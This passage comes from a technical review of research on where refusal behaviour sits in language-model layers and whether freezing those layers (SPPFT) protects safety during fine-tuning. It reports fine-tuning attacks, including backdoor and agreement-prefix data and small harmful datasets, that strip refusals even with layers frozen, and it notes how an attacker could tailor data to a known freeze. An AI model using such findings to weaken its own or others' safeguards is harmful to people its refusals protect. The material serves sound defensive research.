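Here $V$ is the set of test prompts, $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and $p_{l,i}$ is the probability of harm that the classifier for layer $l$ assigns to prompt $i$. A confident wrong answer adds far more to the loss than a confident right answer, which adds almost nothing. The layers with the lowest loss count as safety-critical. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the three layers with the lowest loss were 13, 17 and 18. Sun and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the scan with two other sets of prompts.

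The choice of exactly these three layers probably depends on small differences. Lee and colleagues' probes, described earlier, did almost equally well at every depth tested in Llama-3.1-8B, probably because the residual stream carries the information forward. The layer with the lowest loss may just be where the information is slightly easier to extract.

How the classifiers are trained can also affect the ranking. Sun and colleagues train each classifier with the same learning rate for 50 passes through the data. Vectors tend to get longer in deeper layers, and a classifier can reach a low loss faster when its inputs are larger, so some of the difference between layers may come from vector length. Rescaling the vectors to a common length, or training each classifier until it stops improving, would show whether this matters.

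The classifier shows that a layer contains information about harm, but not that the model uses that information there to refuse. Sun and colleagues got less consistent results when they scanned models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, so for those models they used the layers they had found in the corresponding ordinary instruction-tuned models.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

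The methods so far examine the aligned model on its own. To protect it during fine-tuning, it seems more natural to look at what fine-tuning changes. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 worked solutions to mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems. None of the examples was harmful, but the share of harmful requests the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model.

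To see which layers had changed, they used *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, which compares two sets of vectors for the same prompts. Let $X$ be a table with one row per prompt, containing that prompt's vector at some layer of the original model, and let $Y$ be the same table for the fine-tuned model. After subtracting the average row from each table, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

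where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula measures whether prompts that were similar to each other in the original model are still similar in the fine-tuned one. It gives 1 if the pattern of similarities is the same, even if the whole set of vectors has rotated or grown, and lower values as the pattern changes.

Fine-tuning on mathematics changes how a model handles every prompt, so a low CKA on harmful prompts wouldn't by itself point to safety. Zhu and colleagues therefore divide the change on 300 harmful prompts by the change on 300 harmless ones:

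$$r_l=\frac{1-\mathrm{CKA}_l^{\text{harmful}}}{1-\mathrm{CKA}_l^{\text{harmless}}}$$

In the 36-layer 3B model, the ratio peaked in layers 20–26 and reached 2.27 at layer 23. In the 28-layer 7B model, it peaked in layers 15–19, with values from 1.25 to 1.50. The researchers call these the *safety-decision layers*.

The peak is clearer in the smaller model than in the 7B model, where layers 5, 6, 9 and 10 also have ratios of 1.31 to 1.33, higher than the 1.25 at layer 19. Zhu and colleagues excluded such early layers because they changed little in absolute terms, and a ratio of two small numbers is unreliable. That is sensible, but the location of the band then depends partly on a judgement about how much change is enough to count.

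CKA also can't detect a uniform shift, which is one of the simplest ways for a model to lose its refusals. If fine-tuning moves the vectors of all harmful prompts by the same amount, away from refusal, subtracting the average row cancels that movement completely, and CKA comes out as 1. Zhu and colleagues measure movement along a refusal direction separately, but they use the CKA ratio to choose the layers.

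They then trained two linear classifiers at every layer. A *harm-perception probe* predicts whether a prompt is harmful. A *safety-decision probe* looks only at harmful prompts and predicts whether the model will refuse or comply, using the model's actual behaviour as the label. After fine-tuning, the harm-perception probe was still about 98% accurate in both models. The safety-decision probe's accuracy fell at every layer to that of always guessing the more common outcome.

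Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harmful requests but no longer act on that recognition. The first claim is convincing and agrees with what Lee and colleagues found after harmful fine-tuning. The second needs more care. The paper's introduction describes the refusal rate as falling to chance, but it was the probe's accuracy that fell to its baseline. The fine-tuned models still declined to fulfil 79.7% (3B) and 74.7% (7B) of the harmful requests. Even before fine-tuning, the 3B model's probe had little room to do better than guessing, because the model refused about 91% of the prompts. At layer 18, where the probe first beat the baseline, its lead was about two prompts in 300.

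After fine-tuning, whether a response is harmful may also be determined later. The fine-tuned models had learned to write out their reasoning before answering, and did so on 46% of the harmful prompts in the 3B model and 60% in the 7B model. Around 40% of the responses with written reasoning were harmful, compared with 1.9% and 4.2% of the others. The probe uses the vector at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so if the outcome is determined during the reasoning, there may be nothing for the probe to detect yet. Even a probe that perfectly predicted which prompts would lead to written reasoning wouldn't beat the baseline, because most of those responses are harmless too.

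The band of layers for these two models may not apply to others. Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B and Qwen2.5-14B did not comply with harmful requests more often after similar training, so they had no comparable loss of refusal to trace to particular layers.

### One network, four answers

These methods could disagree even if each worked perfectly. In an invented example, a four-layer network refuses a request when a warning total ends up above 1. Layer 1 raises a danger flag when the request contains a word like "kill". Layer 2 raises an innocence flag when the context makes the word harmless. Layers 3 and 4 add to the total based only on whether each flag is up, not on how strong it is, so making layer 1 or 2 somewhat stronger or weaker has no effect.

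| Layer | What it contributes | "How do I kill my neighbour?" | "How do I kill a process?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Danger flag | up | up |
| 2 | Innocence flag | down | up |
| 3 | Warning | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| 4 | Warning | +1.2 | −0.21 |
| | **Total** | **2.4 (refuses)** | **0.99 (answers)** |

*Removal* identifies layer 1, because without that layer there is no danger flag, the total is 0, and the network answers the harmful question. Removing layer 2 leaves the harmful question's total at 2.4. Removing layer 3 or layer 4 lowers it to 1.2, which is still enough for the network to refuse.

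*Probing* identifies layer 2. The two questions look the same after layer 1, but after layer 2 a linear classifier can separate them perfectly by subtracting the innocence flag from the danger flag.

*Scaling* picks layer 3. Increasing its output by 20% raises the harmless question's total to 1.23, and the network wrongly refuses. Decreasing it by 20% lowers the total to 0.75, and the network answers. Layer 4 has the opposite effect: strengthening it lowers the total to about 0.95, and weakening it raises the total to about 1.03. Changes of 10% lead to the same refusals and answers. SLDR's formula therefore gives layer 3 a score of +10 and layer 4 a score of −5, although each changes the result for one prompt at both settings. Layer 4 contributes half of the warning for the harmful question, but its score makes it look as if it suppresses refusal.

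Now suppose fine-tuning on harmful examples changes only layer 4, which learns to add −1.5 to the total for harmful questions. The total falls to −0.3, so the network answers. *Comparing* each layer's contribution before and after training identifies layer 4. Freezing layers 1, 2 and 3 would not have prevented this change.

The four methods measure different things, and each result is correct for what its method measures. The results seem to contradict each other because they are all called "the safety layers."

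### Where each method puts the layers

The table below puts the published results on a common scale, with 0% at the input and 100% at the output. The conversion assumes that every paper numbers layers from 0. In a 32-layer model, an error of one layer would shift a result by about 3 percentage points.

It also includes three rankings that Zhang and colleagues computed from other defences for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Panacea* looks for the change in weights that most raises the model's loss on harmful examples, which makes harmful answers less likely. The ranking uses the size of that change in each layer. *Targeted Vaccine* measures how strongly harmful training data push on each layer's vectors. *Surgery* looks at attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content.

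| Method | Model | Layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal (Zhao and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | 4–6 | 13–22% |
| Removal (Zhao and colleagues) | Mistral-7B | 2–6 | 6–22% |
| Scaling a band (Li, Yao and colleagues) | Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 19–47% |
| Scaling a band (Li, Yao and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 19–41% |
| Scaling single layers, top five (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8, 10, 12, 13, 15 | between 25% and 50% |
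| Linear classifier, top three (Sun and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13, 17, 18 | 41–44% and 53–59% |
| CKA ratio (Zhu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 20–26 | 56–75% |
| CKA ratio (Zhu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15–19 | 54–71% |
| Protective weight change, top five (*Panacea*) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8, 9, 11, 12, 17 | between 25% and 56% |
| Push from harmful data, top five (*Targeted Vaccine*) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0, 1, 16, 18, 19 | 0–6% and 50–63%, without layer 17 |
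| Attention sinks, top five (*Surgery*) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0–4 | 0–16% |

Li, Yao and colleagues say their band for Llama-2 is entirely different from the one found by removal. This is a slight exaggeration, since both published bands include layer 6, but one shared layer is little agreement for two methods applied to the same model.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct allows the widest comparison. Layer 13 has the highest score in SLDR's test and is also one of the three layers that linear classifiers select. Otherwise, the rankings overlap about as much as random selections would. SLDR's top ten layers include four of *Panacea*'s top ten, four of *Targeted Vaccine*'s and two of *Surgery*'s, while two sets of ten layers drawn at random from 32 would share about three on average. SLDR and *Panacea* share two of their top five layers, compared with 0.8 expected by chance, but that is weak evidence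 of a connection.

### Different quantities or noisy measurements?

In the table, the layers found by removal, scaling, classifiers and CKA run roughly from early to late. This order would make sense if the model processed a request in stages. The early layers would extract the prompt's meaning, so removing them would disrupt everything that follows. Later layers would represent the request as harmful, which a classifier could detect from some point onwards. Still later layers would turn that representation into a refusal, and fine-tuning on reasoning data may disturb this step.

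The evidence for this explanation is thin because the methods were mostly tried on different models. The latest bands all come from Qwen, and the earliest from Llama-2 and Mistral. Running removal on Qwen2.5-7B, or the CKA comparison on a Llama model that has lost its refusals, would show how much of the ordering comes from the methods rather than the models.

There is better evidence that at least some of the methods measure different things. Zhu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both found models that had lost some or nearly all of their refusals while a classifier could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, so recognising harm is separable from refusing. A provider therefore can't use a classifier's score to identify which layers produce refusals. The signs in SLDR's results also show that a layer can either increase or decrease refusal, a distinction that neither a classifier's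 loss nor a CKA ratio can express.

Sensitivity to scaling also doesn't indicate where fine-tuning acts. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of its training loss and changes whichever weights reduce that loss fastest, and there is no particular reason for these to be the weights whose scaling most affects over-refusal. In the 3B model, fine-tuning evidently acts beyond the layers with the highest CKA ratios, since the safety-direction penalty that Zhu and colleagues based on their results worked only when it covered layers 19–32.

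Noise is also a large part of the problem, at least for scaling. When Li, Su and colleagues repeated the band search on Llama-2 with different harmless prompts, the upper edge moved from layer 14 to layers between 16 and 29. This shift is larger than the gap between the published scaling and removal results for this model. If one method's results can vary this much, a difference between two methods' results doesn't show that they measure different things.

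Both explanations are probably right, but for different methods. Removal, classifiers and before-and-after comparisons measure such different things that better measurement would probably not make them agree. The two scaling methods measure nearly the same thing, so with enough prompts and the same model they should produce compatible results. If they still disagreed, that would be a good reason to doubt that scaling identifies anything stable.

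### What a fair comparison would need

To compare the methods, researchers would have to run them all on the same checkpoint, with the same chat template and prompts. The harmful and harmless prompts should match in topic and style, or the methods may locate layers that respond to differences in vocabulary rather than harmfulness. Each method should score every layer, because a published band of layers doesn't show whether the layers just outside it were nearly as good. Repeating each method on fresh samples of prompts would show how much its results vary, which gives a baseline for judging the differences between methods.

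Showing which layers are worth choosing also requires a common test of usefulness, and Sun and colleagues come closest to providing one. Their method copies the feed-forward part of three chosen layers, trains the copies to handle harmful requests safely, and trains a small router to decide when to use them. They ran it on three sets of layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same training and the same number of added weights. On 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, the original model avoided the worst harmfulness rating in 65.2% of its answers. That share rose to 76.0% with layers 8–10, 88.4% with layers 13–15 and 90.8% with their own choice of 13, 17 and 18.

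The best and worst sets differ by 37 prompts out of 250, which is decent evidence that the choice of layers matters for this method. The best two differ by only six. The results are weaker evidence against the rival methods, because Sun and colleagues chose the layers that represented them. They used layers 8–10 for the safety layers of Li, Yao and colleagues, who had found a band of seven layers in a slightly different model, and layers 13–15 for another defence called MSCP. A stricter test would have used each rival method to select three layers in this model.

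The test also has to match the purpose. Adding trained copies to a layer tests how easy it is to install new safety behaviour there, and layers 13, 17 and 18 may be excellent for that. But a provider that wants to freeze layers needs to know how much refusal survives fine-tuning when those layers are frozen, compared with freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

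## Freezing the located layers during fine-tuning

Li, Yao and colleagues used their bands of safety layers to build a defence called Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), in which the provider freezes the model's band and trains everything else. In the original tests, on three kinds of training data with no overtly harmful content, SPPFT prevented 86% to 95% of the rise in harmful answers that full fine-tuning caused.

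### The algorithm

SPPFT changes very little about an ordinary training run:

1. Locate the band, from layer $a$ to layer $b$, in the aligned model.
2. Run fine-tuning as usual, computing the gradient of the loss for the weights of every layer.
3. Before each update, set the gradients of layers $a$ to $b$ to zero.
4. Update all the other weights.

With $\theta_l$ for the weights of layer $l$, $g_l$ for their gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, each step is

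$$\theta_l \leftarrow \theta_l-\eta\,m_l\,g_l,\qquad m_l=\begin{cases}0 & a\le l\le b\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A zero gradient doesn't always keep a weight frozen, because AdamW, a common optimiser, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and standard software applies this shrinkage even when the gradient is zero. Leaving the band's weights out of the optimiser avoids the problem. Under LoRA, the equivalent of SPPFT is to add no trainable weights to the layers in the band.

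Gradients still pass back through the frozen layers to reach the layers before them. In Llama-3, training can therefore adjust layers 0–5 according to how their outputs affect what the frozen layers 6–12 compute.

### How much is frozen, and what it saves

Li, Yao and colleagues report that SPPFT needs less computation than full fine-tuning. Training a layer involves three calculations that take similar amounts of computation: the forward pass, the gradient for the layer's inputs and the gradient for its weights. A frozen layer in the middle of the network still needs the first two, because the layers before it are being trained, so freezing it saves about a third of that layer's computation.

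| Model | Layers frozen | Share of layers | Estimated saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7 of 32 | 22% | 7% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 9 of 32 | 28% | 9% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6 of 18 | 33% | 11% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 5 of 32 | 16% | 5% |

The true savings are probably a little smaller, since these estimates leave out the large matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. Freezing the first seven layers of Llama-3 and its input embeddings would save about twice as much as freezing layers 6–12, because the gradient calculation could stop before reaching the frozen layers.

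The memory saving is more useful. Seven layers of Llama-3-8B hold about 1.5 billion weights, and Adam-family optimisers keep two running averages for every weight they train. If each average takes four bytes, freezing the band saves about 12 gigabytes. LoRA saves far more, so a provider whose main concern is cost has little reason to choose SPPFT.

### Tests on data that look harmless

Li, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned all four models, once with SPPFT and once with every layer free to change. They measured the *harmful rate*, the share of malicious test questions that a model answers instead of refusing. The training data came in three kinds:

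- *Normal data* are ordinary instructions and answers.
- *Implicit-attack data* look equally harmless, but every answer opens with a phrase of agreement.
- *Backdoor data* plant a hidden trigger.

The table gives the average rise in the harmful rate, in percentage points.

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | SPPFT | Share of the rise prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25.53 | 3.51 | 86% |
| Implicit attack | 58.03 | 2.84 | 95% |
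| Backdoor | 57.93 | 4.42 | 92% |

Under full fine-tuning, the implicit-attack and backdoor data did more than twice as much damage as the normal data, but with SPPFT all three did about the same small amount.

For an honest customer with normal data, the rise of 25.53 points may reflect a weak baseline. Kim and colleagues removed most of a similar loss of safety in Llama-2 by choosing better training settings, without freezing anything. A fair test would compare SPPFT with full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate, with both tuned to the same task accuracy. The choice of settings seems less likely to explain the result on implicit-attack data, which directly teaches the model to open with agreement.

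### Why the freeze might work

That result is surprising at first because the layers after the band can still change. They could easily learn to begin every answer with "Sure", and the model would then start agreeing to malicious requests too, however well the frozen band identified them as malicious.

One possible explanation is that the normal and implicit-attack data contain only harmless requests, so training on them increases the later layers' general tendency toward compliance without specifically training them to disregard the band's warning signal. Suppose, for illustration, that this signal is 3 for a malicious request and 0 for a normal one, and that the later layers produce a refusal when the signal exceeds the model's tendency to comply, which starts at 1. Training on compliant answers raises that tendency to 2, but the model still refuses malicious requests because 3 is larger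 than 2. If training could also change the band and weakened its signal to 1.5, the model would comply.

If this explanation is right, freezing should be much less effective once harmful requests appear in the training data, because the model can then reduce its loss by complying when the warning is present. If training raises the tendency to agree to 4, or stops later layers from responding to the warning, the model complies even though the frozen band is unchanged. The explanation is speculative and the results above don't test it, but it makes the experiments with harmful training data especially important.

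### Adding harmful examples

Li, Yao and colleagues tested fine-tuning on harmful data with Llama-2 and Phi-3, which have the widest and narrowest bands of the three 32-layer models. They mixed 1,000 normal examples with 50, 100 or 200 harmful ones, so 4.8%, 9.1% or 16.7% of the data was harmful. According to Baek's seminar slides, which summarise the results for all four kinds of data together, SPPFT led to a much lower harmful rate than full fine-tuning, with similar task performance.

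Lee and colleagues describe the original evaluation as using only backdoor and ordinary instruction data, which overlooks this test. They are right that the evaluation doesn't cover every case. A file that is at least five-sixths harmless is a reasonable model of contamination, or of an attacker who wants the file to look harmless, but it is weaker evidence about a user who uploads only harmful examples. Even with the largest share of harmful data, most of the gradient still comes from ordinary examples, some of which may reinforce behaviour that competes with what the harmful examples teach.

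The same paper compares SPPFT with Lisa, a defence that alternates between training on the customer's data and training on a separate set of safety examples. Lisa also adds a penalty when the weights drift too far during either phase. The provider has to supply the safety examples and use part of every training run on them. SPPFT needs prompts to locate the band once for each model, but no safety examples during fine-tuning. Lisa doesn't depend on finding the right layers, which is a considerable advantage given how much the upper edge of the band moved when Li, Su and colleagues repeated the search. The comparisons also include a method that freezes selected safety-related neurons instead of whole layers.

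### Does the location matter?

Freezing any seven layers leaves fewer weights to train, which may limit the harmful behavior the model learns, wherever those layers are. A provider therefore can't confirm that it froze the right layers just by showing that the model does better than one with full fine-tuning. To test whether location matters, Li, Yao and colleagues also froze layers before the band, layers after it, or only part of it. They report that none of these alternatives preserved refusal as well as freezing the whole band.

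Of these controls, freezing layers after the band is potentially the most informative. Llama-3 has 19 layers after its seven-layer band, so researchers can freeze seven of them and change only the location. They can't do this before the band, because both Llama-3 and Llama-2 have only six layers there, and Llama-2's band has nine. Freezing only part of the band also changes the number of frozen layers. If it protects less, the reason could be that every layer in the band matters, or simply that fewer layers are frozen.

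Freezing layers at only one location after the band is also a limited control. The best test would freeze many different sets of seven layers and rank the published band among them by how well each set preserves alignment. This would show whether the band is unusually protective or whether, for example, most sets in the first half of the network work about equally well. Because the band's edges are uncertain, a provider could also use the results to see how much protection changes when the band moves by a layer or two.

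### The protection claimed

The two main assumptions in SPPFT's threat model are that the provider filters out overtly harmful data and that the user doesn't know which layers are frozen.

The assumption about filtering is the weaker of the two. The moderation tool in Qi and colleagues' experiments would have let 83 of 100 harmful instructions through. That number is between the two lower doses in the harmful-data test, so this test is a better guide to real conditions than the ones on harmless-looking data. At the same detection rate, a filter would let through 830 examples from a file of 1,000, far more than any dose in the original tests.

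Keeping the frozen band secret probably matters less than it seems to. A customer who uploads a file doesn't choose which layers to train, and gradient descent updates whichever layers are unfrozen. If harmful examples can remove refusal through those layers, the attacker doesn't need to know about SPPFT. Knowing the band would still help someone design data for that particular freeze, because they could train a local copy with the same layers frozen and keep the examples that do the most damage. For an open model, they could find the band by following the published procedure, or look it up if the model is one of the original four.

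Baek points out in the slides that the original tests included no strong and varied jailbreaks. The harmful rates above therefore don't rule out that a fine-tuned model refuses plainly worded malicious questions almost as often as before but is easier to trick with elaborate ones.

### What freezing costs in learning

SPPFT is only worthwhile if the model can still learn the customer's task. Li, Yao and colleagues report that it performs about as well as full fine-tuning on the fine-tuning task and on MMLU. The task scores are the relevant evidence of whether the model learned as much as it would have with every layer free, since an unchanged MMLU score shows only that fine-tuning did little damage to general knowledge. But an aligned model that already follows instructions well may not need to learn much from ordinary instruction data. Testing on a harder task could show that freezing layers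 limits learning in ways these scores miss.

There is some reason to expect that freezing these layers will hurt performance on the fine-tuning task. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that training only certain middle layers, which they call *Mid-Block Efficient Tuning*, can work better than training all of them. They divided each OLMo2 model into five equal segments and attached LoRA only to selected segments, keeping the total number of trainable weights nearly constant. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

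| Model | Best choice of segments, counted from the input | Accuracy | LoRA in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | second | 37.5% | 28% |
| OLMo2-13B | second, third and fourth | 30% | 27% |
| OLMo2-32B | second and third | 32% | 29% |

The second segment appears in all three. In a 32-layer model such as OLMo2-7B, it covers roughly layers 6 to 12, almost the same range as Llama-3's safety band. The two papers therefore give conflicting advice, since one recommends training only these layers for accuracy and the other recommends freezing them for safety.

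The conflict may be less serious than it looks, because Zhao, Gong and colleagues show that the second segment can be sufficient for learning mathematics, not that it is necessary. If the remaining layers can learn the task nearly as well without it, SPPFT would reduce performance only slightly. To test this, researchers would need to train every segment except the second and compare the result with training them all.

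The size of the advantage is also uncertain. It is 9.5 points in the 7B model but only 3 in the larger two, and these figures come from the best of several combinations for each model, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. Oddly, both larger models scored below the 7B model. This suggests that the training setup was limiting their accuracy, and a different setup might change which segments do best. In a second set of tests, the best location was a little deeper. With OLMo2-13B divided into tenths, accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, peaked at 47.7% in the fifth tenth. The third, fourth and sixth tenths were all within a point of that, while the last reached only 38.2%. Zhao, Gong and colleagues describe the useful region as a broad plateau, so a provider should still have good layers to train after freezing some of it.

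Fine-tuning changes the later layers most, but those aren't the layers that support learning best. When the same researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-13B on a downstream task, the change in the attention weights was smallest in the early layers, at about 0.05, and rose after the midpoint to more than 0.10 in the last layer. Internal representations follow a similar pattern. In OLMo2-32B, they were nearly the same before and after instruction training until layer 56 (CKA above 0.98), then diverged, with CKA falling to about 0.94 by the last layer.

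They suggest that the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens as it travels back through the network. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation if they used an Adam-type optimiser, which largely compensates for differences in gradient size. The measure also leaves out the feed-forward weights, which make up most of each layer.

If the same pattern holds in aligned models, SPPFT freezes layers that would have changed relatively little anyway. That could explain why freezing them has so little effect on task scores. It also makes it somewhat less clear that changes to these layers remove refusal, though a small change in the right place can have a large effect. In the OLMo2 results, the size of a segment's change was an unreliable guide to its importance. The last segment changed most under ordinary training, yet training it alone in OLMo2-1B gave 13.5% on GSM8K, compared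 with 19% for LoRA in every layer.

A test on Llama-3-8B comes closer to the models for which safety bands are known. *DiaBlo*'s method trains only small square blocks along the diagonal of each weight matrix. In one experiment, *DiaBlo* (2025) restricts this training to eight neighbouring layers at a time:

| Layers trained | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 60.67% |
| 8–15 | 58.92% |
| 16–23 | 40.47% |
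| 24–31 | 31.63% |

The first half of the network is much better for learning mathematics than the second, and Llama-3's safety band lies entirely in the first half. But freezing the band would still leave nine of the first half's sixteen layers trainable. Training layers 0–7 alone gave an accuracy only about seven points below the 67.68% that the method reached in a separate experiment without this restriction, so nine early layers plus the whole second half could probably do at least as well. The high score for layers 0–7 conflicts with the result for OLMo2-13B, where training the first segment alone reached only 22%. The best place to learn mathematics evidently depends on the model or the training method, so a provider can't tell from either paper how much a freeze would impair learning.

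Freezing a large share of a model need not greatly reduce its accuracy on the fine-tuning task. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes a defence that freezes selected coefficients instead of whole layers. Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on GSM8K with this method, reached 38.8% accuracy with 1% of the coefficients frozen, a high of 40.4% with 30% frozen, and 37.8% with 50% frozen. Freezing a contiguous band of layers is a different restriction, but these figures suggest that the model has much more capacity than a task of this kind needs.

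The unchanged task scores for SPPFT are believable, because a model can usually learn a task in many ways and most of them remain available when a fifth or a third of its layers are frozen. Freezing could still lower scores significantly on difficult tasks, or when the frozen band is wide, as it is in gemma. Fine-tuning on mathematics with and without the band frozen would be an easy test and would resolve much of this uncertainty.

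If the unfrozen layers can learn mathematics while the band stays frozen, they may be just as able to learn to comply with harmful requests. Lee and colleagues tested this by freezing the published bands in all four models and training only on harmful examples. They found far less protection than the original results had suggested.

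## How much harmful data a freeze withstands

Lee and colleagues froze many of the layers in six aligned checkpoints and fine-tuned the rest on 5 to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The checkpoints represent four model families: Meta's Llama 3.1 (Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu-3-8B), OLMo-2 (7B and 13B), Qwen2.5 (14B) and Yi-1.5 (9B). The researchers left out Mistral-7B because it refused only 16–18% of the harmful test requests before fine-tuning, so there was little refusal behavior to remove.

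The frozen region runs from the input up to a depth that the researchers measured for each model by patching its internal states (explained in the next section). It covers 18 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B and 40 of 48 in Yi, many more than the published SPPFT bands. Most runs used LoRA, with adapters only in the unfrozen layers.

Each run has a *matched control* that freezes the same number of layers at the opposite end of the network, to test whether the location of the frozen layers matters. The two frozen regions can overlap a lot. In Yi, they share 32 of their 40 layers, so the two runs differ only in whether the last eight or the first eight layers are trainable.

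The researchers trained each model with three different random seeds per setting and usually tested it on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. They counted a coherent answer as a refusal if it contained an explicit refusal phrase near the start. They separately used Llama Guard to classify whether each answer was unsafe.

### One hundred harmful examples

When the training data consisted entirely of 100 harmful examples, the freeze did not preserve refusal in any of the six models. The ranges below cover the three seeds.

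| Model | Frozen layers | Refusal before training | Refusal after, with freeze | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe, with freeze | Unsafe, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 88–96% |
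| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

The same frozen models refused at most 4% of requests in each of the paper's evaluations. Refusal under the matched control was also very low, at 7% or less.

Lee and colleagues repeated the Llama-3.1-8B test with full fine-tuning, and refusal again ended at 0–1% with the first 18 layers frozen, so LoRA doesn't explain the loss of refusal. The matched control learned the harmful examples much less well, with a training loss of 0.39–0.42 compared with 0.14–0.16 under the freeze, but its refusals also disappeared. A model can evidently stop refusing long before it learns to reproduce the harmful answers, so making those answers harder to learn may do little to protect refusal.

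### Answers that neither refuse nor help

The freeze looks somewhat better by unsafe rate. It lowered that rate on all six models, whereas the matched control made little difference except on Qwen. The two measures differ because many answers from the frozen models contained no standard refusal phrase but also gave no harmful help.

Without a freeze, Llama Guard rated 131 of 1,800 answers safe although they contained no refusal phrase. With the freeze, there were 535 such answers. Nearly all of the 535 were fluent, and 360 contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. They typically repeated the request and then commented on it. For example, when asked to create a program that steals a company's data, the fine-tuned Llama repeated the instruction and added that doing so is "highly illegal and unethical." A human reader would probably call that a refusal, but the phrase search didn't count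 it as one.

The refusal rate therefore understates what the freeze achieves. If a provider mainly cares whether users get harmful help, the unsafe rate is the better measure. How much the two measures differ depends on the model. OLMo-2-13B gave 161 answers out of 300 that were safe without an explicit refusal, while Llama-3.1-8B gave 27 out of 300.

Even by this measure, the protection is too weak to rely on. The six original models gave unsafe answers to at most 9% of the requests. With the freeze, the rate was between 23% and 92%. On OLMo-2-13B, it varied from 23% to 63% depending only on the seed.

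### Leaving only one or two layers trainable

Lee and colleagues then froze almost the whole network and trained the rest, again on 100 harmful examples. On four of the six models, training only the last layer removed most refusals.

| Model | Refusal, last two layers trainable | Refusal, last layer trainable | Unsafe, last two layers trainable | Unsafe, last layer trainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
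| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–1% | 0–3% | 63–71% | 45–62% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 1–4% | 0–4% | 8–20% | 51–61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6–13% | 7–10% | 0–3% | 0–3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1–6% | 6–11% | 39–64% | 29–59% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33–50% | 66–73% | 10–17% | 3–5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 71–78% | 90–96% | 0–1% | 0% |

The two OLMo models are the exceptions. With one trainable layer, OLMo-2-13B kept nearly all its refusals, and with four it still refused 57–69% of requests. Both models refused less when the one or two trainable layers were at the *input* end. With its first two layers trainable, for example, OLMo-2-13B refused only 1–3% of requests.

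A difference in architecture might explain this. OLMo 2 rescales the output of each attention and feed-forward sublayer before adding it to the residual stream. LoRA can change the direction of what a layer adds, but the rescaling makes it hard to increase the size. One or two layers may therefore be unable to override a refusal that the earlier layers have already prepared. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

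Such a strict freeze would probably limit how well a customer could fine-tune the model for their own task. The paper gives no task scores for these runs, but *DiaBlo* reports poor mathematics results from training only the last eight layers, which suggests that a model would learn little from training one or two. The results on the other four models are also discouraging, because they suggest that a model needs much less capacity to stop refusing than to learn a useful skill.

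Qwen was unusual in that it rarely refused explicitly with one or two trainable layers, yet Llama Guard rated almost none of its answers unsafe. The freeze would seem to have failed if judged by refusals alone, even though it worked almost perfectly by Llama Guard's ratings.

Freezing all but the first four layers did not protect any of the six models well. Refusal rates fell to 0–32%, and 50–95% of answers were unsafe. This is a problem for any defence that freezes a band in the middle of the network, because such a defence leaves the earliest layers free to change.

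### The published bands

The bands that Li, Yao and colleagues published all have this weakness because they begin at layer 6 or later. Lee and colleagues froze those bands in the original four models and trained everything else except the input and output embeddings on 100 harmful examples. This follows SPPFT, but with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. For each control, they froze an equally wide band higher in the network. Before training, all four models refused at least 93% of the test requests.

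| Model | Published band | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal, published band frozen | Refusal, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 11–15 | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

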